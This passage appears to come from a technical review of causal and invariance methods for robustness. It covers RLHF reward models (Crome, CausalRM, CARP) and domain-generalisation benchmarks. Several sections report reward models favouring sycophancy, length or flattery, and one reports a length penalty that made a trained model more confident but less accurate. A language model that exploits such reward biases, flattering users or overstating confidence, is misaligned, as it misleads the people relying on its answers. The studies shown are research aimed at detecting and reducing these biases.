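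Crome was tested with best-of-N selection, in which a fixed language model writes N answers and the reward model selects one. With N = 32, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's selection on 44.8% of prompts and the ordinary reward model's on 21.9%. This is a weaker test than reinforcement learning, because the language model isn't trained with the reward and so never adapts to the reward model's errors.

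### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid both edits and named traits. Their method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. Only the causal part determines the reward. The loss is

preference loss + λ₁ · information in both parts + λ₂ · reconstruction error − λ₃ · adversary's loss

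The second term limits how much information each part holds, and the third requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation. The adversary predicts the preference from the non-causal part, and training makes that prediction as hard as possible.

Yang and colleagues tested both the reward models and the language models trained with them. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics datasets not used in training. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also change the representation.

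| Reward model | Accuracy in ranking answers | Accuracy of the trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM did best on both measures, though its lead over GoalRM in the second column is only about one point. Ranking accuracy predicted the results of training poorly. GoalRM ranked answers least accurately but produced the second-best language model. InfoRM ranked them slightly better, but its language model often failed to give the final answer in the required format. In open-ended dialogue on new datasets, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM language model to the ordinary one in 51.3% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary one in 16.1%.

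Another experiment compared CausalRM with Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty, which *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had left out of its own tests because the code was not public. In training, 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones began with a stock phrase. In the test, the phrase appeared equally often in both. CausalRM ranked 70.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 67.1% for the MMD penalty and 59.2% for ordinary training. These figures are for the reward model alone.

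It is unclear why CausalRM ignores the phrase. The phrase predicts the preference in training, so keeping it in the causal part lowers the preference loss. The adversary also pushes the phrase out of the non-causal part, as it does anything predictive. Nothing in the objective distinguishes a good reason for a preference from a bad one. The limit on information may remove weak cues, but this phrase was strong. The experiments are encouraging, but they give little reason to think the method would remove a different bias.

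Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, add an explicit assumption, namely that spurious traits don't depend on the prompt. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer, using four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Features that the four answers share are likely to reflect the prompt, while quirks of style should average out. The decoder's error s is low when the answer fits the prompt, and it enters the loss as

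−log σ(r_w − r_l + k · (s_w − s_l))

where w marks the preferred answer and l the rejected one. In effect, the trained model's reward is the ordinary reward minus k · s.

The decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of test cases. The error was no better than chance at separating preferred from rejected answers, so it does not measure overall quality. On a 9-billion-parameter model, CARP raised the RewardBench score from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. On a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher than CARP, 75.5% to 74.5%.

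In best-of-8 selection, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, while the unadjusted win rate did not change. Lu and colleagues did not train a language model with the reward either.

CARP lowered safety scores on both models, because a refusal has little to do with the content of a harmful request. Switching off the extra term in extreme cases reduced the problem. An answer that repeats the user's mistaken opinion should make the prompt easier to reconstruct, so CARP may be weak against this kind of sycophancy.

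| Method | What it needs besides preference pairs | Evidence from a language model trained with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty (Wang and colleagues) | The trait's value for each answer | Yes |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | A language model to name qualities and edit answers | No, only best-of-N |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | Nothing | Yes |
| CARP (Lu and colleagues) | Several answers per prompt | No, only best-of-8 |

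All four studies used models of 9 billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to the largest systems.

### Flawed edits and unnamed traits

Crome's "causal" qualities are those a language model identifies as important, and its edits are limited by how well that model writes. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B, the pairwise version's gain on RewardBench over ordinary training fell from 6.6 to 4.5 points, so the choice of editing model clearly matters. They take the remaining gain as evidence that the method does more than copy the stronger model's knowledge, which seems fair.

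A reward built from an explicit list of qualities can still favour the wrong ones. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward whose weights on named behaviours were fitted to a language model's preferences. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the guidelines given to that model explicitly discouraged sycophancy. One remedy is to fix the sign of each weight in advance, so that the data determine only its size.

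Edits also tend to change more than one thing. A language model asked to make an answer longer may also correct its spelling or make its tone more formal. *RATE* (2024) addresses this when measuring how a trait affects the reward. It rewrites each answer twice, once to change the trait and once to change it back, and compares the two rewrites, so that both contain the unintended changes that rewriting introduces. The estimates differed significantly from those based on a single rewrite. Crome's causal pairs use single rewrites, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that other traits may change along with the intended one. Crome's neutral pairs include these edited answers partly to cancel such side effects.

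Methods that target known biases, such as the edits in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), leave the reward model free to rely on other traits. Lamparth and colleagues showed what can follow when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a penalty on length:

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
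| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |

In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened a language model's answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. They call this reward bias substitution, and suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score too low. The experiment used one reward model and one language model, with four runs per setting.

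Benchmarks for reward models cannot reliably show whether correcting a reward bias will improve the language model. Lamparth and colleagues proved that the same reward, correction and benchmark data can produce a better language model with one reference model and a worse one with another. Every score computed from the benchmark data is identical in the two cases, even if it uses the true quality of each answer. Distinguishing the two cases requires answers from language models optimised with and without the correction, along with measurements of traits that the correction did not target. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported all of this evidence.

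## Testing the trained model, and what comparisons on real data show

A causal penalty usually reduces accuracy somewhat on data like the training data, so it is worth using only if it raises accuracy in new environments. A fair test of this depends on how carefully the researcher tunes the ordinary model, how they choose the penalty's strength, and whether the test environment changes the correlation that the penalty should remove. Different choices can make the same method look better or worse than the ordinary model.

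### A test procedure

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether a penalty stops its chest-scan model from relying on scanner marks.

1. Name the suspected spurious feature and find an environment where its link with the target weakens or reverses, such as a hospital with a new scanner. Reserve this as the test environment.
2. Set aside another environment for choosing settings, ideally one where the link is already weaker than in training.
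3. Tune an ERM baseline as hard as the penalised model, with the same network, pretrained weights, data augmentation and number of trial settings.
4. Choose the penalty's strength without using the test environment, by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Repeat the whole search several times, because one method may win only by drawing luckier settings.
6. For each test environment, report accuracy on held-out training-environment data, OOD accuracy and the shift gap. Add two reference points: a model that always gives the most common answer, and an ordinary model trained in the test environment itself.

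The reference points help prevent two misreadings. If 10% of patients are ill in every environment, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 90% of the time and has a shift gap of zero, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a model relies on causal features. If a model trained in the test environment does no better than the ERM baseline, any penalty had little room to improve on that baseline.

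### How the tuning rule can decide the winner

In the training environments of the coloured digits, colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy on average, compared with 75% for shape. A researcher who picks settings by accuracy on held-out training data will therefore choose a model that uses colour, although that model fails in the test environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They built DomainBed to run nine algorithms on seven image datasets under three rules for choosing settings, with 20 random settings per algorithm and three repetitions of the entire study, which came to 45,900 networks. These are their results for the coloured digits, averaged over the choice of test environment:

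| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only in the last row, where the researcher selects the model using answers from the test environment. Under the middle rule, each trial trains on just one of the dataset's three environments, because one is reserved for the test and another is left out. One environment is too few for IRM's penalty, which works by comparing environments.

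On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind ERM on average, even with settings chosen on the test environment. Over all seven, no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules. ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, including Office-Home, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and they note that rival methods might gain from the same changes. Some earlier gains over ERM probably came from weak baselines.

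They recommended that every method come with its own rule for choosing settings, and that researchers disclose when they tuned a result on the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) questions other parts of the protocol. It points out that the standard definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, which may already carry information about the supposedly unseen environment, and that under this definition researchers score a method on a single test environment.

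The mix of training environments also affects the results. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth environment to the coloured digits. When its colours matched the label 70% of the time, a weaker version of the usual pattern, the baseline methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than in the others. When the added environment reversed the pattern instead, the worst result was much closer to the typical one. Adding a single training environment that reverses the pattern can thus give much of the benefit expected from a penalty.

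### Sixteen tasks with named features

Because tables have named columns, Nastl and Hardt could test causal features directly. Their 16 classification tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they sorted the columns by causal role, using published research, official sources and a medical practitioner's advice. In the diabetes task, the model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed, and the environments are racial groups.

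| Group | Rule for including a feature | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | It almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, former smoking, marital status |
| Arguably causal | It is causal, or it plausibly affects the target, even if the target may affect it too | The above, plus obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
| Anticausal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, health insurance |

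Obesity is only arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

On each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and a range of robustness methods. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, they added five causal methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They trained 42,000 models for the main results.

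- Using all features gave the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in new ones, up to the error bars.
- The arguably causal features beat the strictly causal ones on all 16 tasks.
- Accuracy fell significantly less in new environments with all features than with the causal ones on seven tasks. The causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the majority answer.
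- Five tasks had anticausal features. Alone, these predicted no better than a constant guess in training, and on two tasks they failed badly in the new environment. Adding them to the causal or arguably causal features nevertheless raised OOD accuracy on all five.
- None of the causal methods improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. IRM was indistinguishable from a model trained on one of the two causal selections on three of the eight tasks, and risk extrapolation on four.

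Algorithms that search for causes did not help. Invariant causal prediction returned causes on only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results. PC, a classic algorithm based on independence tests, returned causes on four of 14 tasks, and on one of those it listed the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment.

The strictly causal sets were sometimes tiny, with only five of 7,491 columns for hospital mortality, and on seven tasks the resulting models did little more than predict the majority answer. Comparing the arguably causal features with all features is therefore fairer, and the results are closer. The shift gaps for these two sets were indistinguishable on 15 of the 16 tasks. In the diabetes task, the plotted OOD accuracies for every feature set are between roughly 82% and 84%. The study gives strong evidence that discarding non-causal columns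 did not help on these tasks, and weaker evidence that it did much harm when the arguably causal features were kept.

The comparison is less informative about IRM and risk extrapolation, because Nastl and Hardt chose the penalties' strength on the training environments.

To check for mistakes in how they had sorted the features, Nastl and Hardt removed single features from the causal sets and tried 500 random sets per task. Some of these smaller sets beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of the better sets lacked the column for the skill being tested. That column is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so even in this exception the better sets left out a causal feature.

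### Whether the theory's conditions held

Machlanski and colleagues replied in 2025 by examining the study's own plots of concept shift, a change between environments in how a feature relates to the target. They chose the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage. In the income task, place of birth and race were labelled causal but had large concept shifts. The same was true of age and two measures of disability in a task about public health insurance. Many non-causal features had little or no shift, so a model that used them gained reliable information.

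The theory guarantees stability only for a mechanism whose inputs are all observed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some features or lacked data on confounders, and criticise the study for not checking each feature's stability first. A third possibility is that a cause has different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which may improve results much more in Tennessee than in California.

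The reply includes a simulation with the equation

y = a·x + s·bᵀr + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. Using every feature works best when s stays at 1, and using x alone works best when s becomes −1. If the features are independent with variance 1, b has length 1 and the noise has variance 1, the mean squared error with every feature is 1 when s is 1 and 5 when s is −1, while with x alone it is 2 in both cases. But the equation makes r an input to y, so strictly speaking r is also a cause, one whose effect changes. The simulation therefore shows the value of dropping unstable features, whatever their causal role.

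The disagreement here is smaller than the exchange suggests. Nastl and Hardt say their findings are consistent with the theory but indicate that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables like these. Machlanski and colleagues provide evidence for this, which supports Nastl and Hardt's conclusion that the "burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques" to find real datasets where the techniques work. Nastl and Hardt suggest two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system.

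Checking each feature's stability first, as the reply suggests, amounts to selecting features by invariance, which would have kept many non-causal columns and dropped several causal ones. Kostin and colleagues add that the available environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and that even when they are, those features may predict the target only weakly.

### Hidden causes as an explanation

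In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) propose that extra features help by partly replacing a hidden confounder. If the confounder differs between environments, the relation between the observed causes and the target changes with it. For instance, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the data don't include the policy, a non-causal column that reflects it supplies some of the missing information.

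In one set of simulated environments, the target rises with a feature within each environment but falls with it in the pooled data. A straight line fitted to the pooled data got the direction wrong, and IRM, V-REx and group robust optimisation behaved similarly. Adding summaries of each environment's features, such as the mean and quantiles, restored the right direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable reduced the error further.

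Their comparison on real tabular data uses Nastl and Hardt's feature groups. The first three numeric columns show average OOD accuracy, and the last shows the shift gap with all features, in percentage points.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% | −8.2 |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% | −10.4 |
| Group robust optimisation | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% | −6.1 |
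| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% | −6.3 |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% | +3.3 |

V-REx has the best shift gap but the lowest accuracy, so the gap should always be reported with accuracy. The arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set for the neural network, group robust optimisation and V-REx.

The gaps between methods deserve caution because each figure averages over five random settings instead of using tuned ones. A badly chosen penalty strength can ruin a model, whereas boosted trees still work across a wide range of settings. The team's slides for ICLR 2026, *When Shifts Happen*, repeat the table and cite the team's paper at that conference, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, as the source of their main theorem. The slides also include a smaller comparison with the same ordering, in which the neural network scored 80.9%, group robust optimisation 79.6% and IRM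 65.5%.

The evidence that hidden confounding causes the shifts is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift in eight real datasets and treated finding them together as a sign of confounding, but other changes can produce the same combination. They estimate concept shift at about 2 for seven of the datasets, but it cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no target, so something is wrong with the estimates. The proxy explanation remains plausible and fits the finding that anticausal features help when added to causal ones.

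### Which benchmarks can show a benefit

A method that removes spurious features can prove itself only where those features do harm. Take models that answer by colour for some of the coloured digits and by shape for the rest. Their accuracy depends on how often colour matches the label in the new environment:

| Share of images answered by colour | Training | New environment, colour matches 80% | New environment, colour matches 10% |
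|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 10% |

In the third column, the models that are more accurate in training are also more accurate in the new environment. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because plotting the two accuracies against each other gives a rising line. Colour is less reliable in the new environment than in training, but it still predicts the label better than shape does, so a method that ignores colour will be less accurate. The line slopes down only if colour matches the label less than 75% of the time.

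Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo derived a general version of this condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024). A benchmark can reward causal features when the non-causal correlation reverses or becomes weak enough compared with the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited the leading datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) and found accuracy on the line in most of them. They concluded that these datasets cannot measure robustness to spurious correlations, and suggested looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic.

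This weakens the case against causal methods, because they were almost guaranteed to tie with ERM on such a benchmark, but it isn't evidence in their favour. If correlations rarely reverse across hospitals or states that weren't chosen for such reversals, that is useful to know when deploying a model in another hospital. A benchmark chosen because its correlations reverse shows what a method can do under that shift, but not how common the shift is.

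Average accuracy can also hide failures on parts of the test data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test data of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher training-environment accuracy did worse. They found coherent groups, some containing more than half of the standard test set. The size and coherence of the groups are important because the method searches for such groups, so finding a few small ones would mean little.

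A falling line does not prove that a benchmark is sound either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on coloured digits and satellite images in which wrong labels in the training data produced a falling line. With the satellite images, the line rose as usual when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

Benchmarks for spurious correlations also rank methods differently. According to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), methods that score higher on Waterbirds, where a bird's species correlates with its background, tend to score lower on NICO++, another benchmark. Choosing a method from a single leaderboard can therefore easily go wrong, and testing on a distribution shift that resembles the expected one is safer.

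### Tests with a deliberate shift

If no available environment reverses the suspected correlation, a researcher can create one. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues did this in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), using the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients. They trained models to predict death in hospital on patients from three regions of the United States and tested them on patients from the South.

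On the unaltered records, ERM trained elsewhere had an AUC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained there. Testing in the South therefore did not involve a real shift, and strengthening the invariance penalties made the predictions worse. The chest X-rays did involve a real shift, since a model trained on the test hospital's own images had an average AUC of 0.894 across eight diagnoses, compared with 0.862 for ERM trained elsewhere. Even so, none of the seven alternatives to ERM was consistently better.

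Zhang and colleagues then added a spurious feature to the intensive-care records, a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. In the South they flipped 90% of the values, so the feature usually matched the wrong outcome. In a separate validation group they flipped half, which made it uninformative. The table gives the AUC in the South for two ways of choosing settings.

| Average share flipped in training | ERM, chosen on training regions | IRM, chosen on training regions | ERM, chosen on validation group | IRM, chosen on validation group |
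|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

The alternatives to ERM improved on it significantly only when the false clue was extremely strong. In the first row, the clue was an exact copy of the outcome in one training region. With settings chosen on the training regions, the best of the seven still reached only 0.400, compared with 0.879 for a model that never had the clue. Changing the rule for choosing settings raised ERM's score by 0.37, several times as much as switching from ERM to IRM under either rule. Choosing settings on the validation group works so well because models that rely on the clue do badly there, and the search discards them.

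More varied training data also helped. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues distorted patients' recorded weight in a way that depended on the outcome. When the size of the distortion varied more between regions, the AUC rose from 0.388 to 0.556 for ERM and from 0.386 to 0.557 for IRM.

A third test used patients resampled so that men were much more likely to die than women in the training regions and less likely in the South. ERM scored 0.652 with the patient's sex as an input and 0.766 without it, while IRM scored 0.648 and 0.760. Removing this one column, which was known to be misleading, raised both methods' scores by about 0.11, even though the model could still partly infer sex from the other data. IRM's penalty did not improve the score in either case.

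Penalties do somewhat better on photographs. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In some versions, each breed appears mostly on its own background in training and on another breed's background in the test. In others, two pairs of breeds swap their pairs of backgrounds between training and test. Every method correctly classified 98–99% of pictures like the training ones. The table gives average accuracy on the changed backgrounds for two sizes of pretrained network.

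| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| CausIRL | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| MMD with an adversarial autoencoder | 71.9% | 70.2% |

CORAL penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the features, and CausIRL is a similar penalty with a causal motivation. Both beat ERM by about seven points on each network, with settings chosen using only the training environments. So a penalty can help when the background really is misleading, even if no test data is used to tune it. But IRM, the best-known causal penalty, helped little or not at all, and CORAL isn't designed to identify causes.

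### Whether scale removes the problem

All of these experiments use models that are small by current standards. One view is that broad pretraining makes the penalties unnecessary. A huge collection of photographs includes cows on beaches, which give a model counterexamples to the rule that a green background means a cow. "Accuracy on the Line" seems to support this view, because its results imply that anything that raises ordinary accuracy, including scale, should also raise OOD accuracy.

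Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) quotes Salaudeen objecting to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees good performance after deployment. His co-author Koyejo gives the example of a 2019 study in which many images of collapsed lungs contained a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model learnt to rely on the tube, so it can miss untreated patients. More images from the same hospitals would contain more tubes, so adding data alone would not correct the error.

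Varied training data also has limits when an important variable is missing. In the earlier example of two clinics, a coughing patient is ill with probability 0.8 in one and 0.31 in the other. A model trained on unlimited data, half from each clinic, but with no record of which clinic a patient attends, will predict 0.63 for every coughing patient. That is too low for the first clinic and about twice the correct figure for the second.

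A large model may be able to handle this if the record contains other hints about the clinic, such as its style of note-taking. The model could then infer which clinic it is and adjust the probability. Scale should therefore help most when the inputs reveal the environment and the training data include similar ones, and least when the deciding variable cannot be inferred from the input. An invariance penalty cannot recover the variable in that case either.

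Recent results suggest that the problem persists. In 2025, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found benchmark subsets on which models with better ordinary accuracy did worse, which directly challenges the argument from accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI also reports spurious correlations in a collection of two million public comments, so the concern extends to language models. In 2026, Fein and colleagues found biases in reward models near the state of the art.

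These studies show that large pretrained models can still rely on misleading features. They do not isolate the effect of scale, and a model may have fewer of these weaknesses than its predecessor but still have some. In the Spawrious experiments, using the larger network raised ERM's accuracy by seven points, about as much as adding CORAL did, but lowered the autoencoder method's accuracy. Those networks are too small for the results to settle what happens in today's largest models.

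A better test would be to train models of several sizes on the same data, with a correlation known to reverse between training and test, and compare ordinary fine-tuning with a tuned penalty at each size. The test examples would have to be created after the models' pretraining data ended, because otherwise a high score could reflect memory, as with GPT-4 and the well-known causal graphs. If the penalty's advantage shrank towards zero as the models grew, scale alone would be enough to deal with that correlation.
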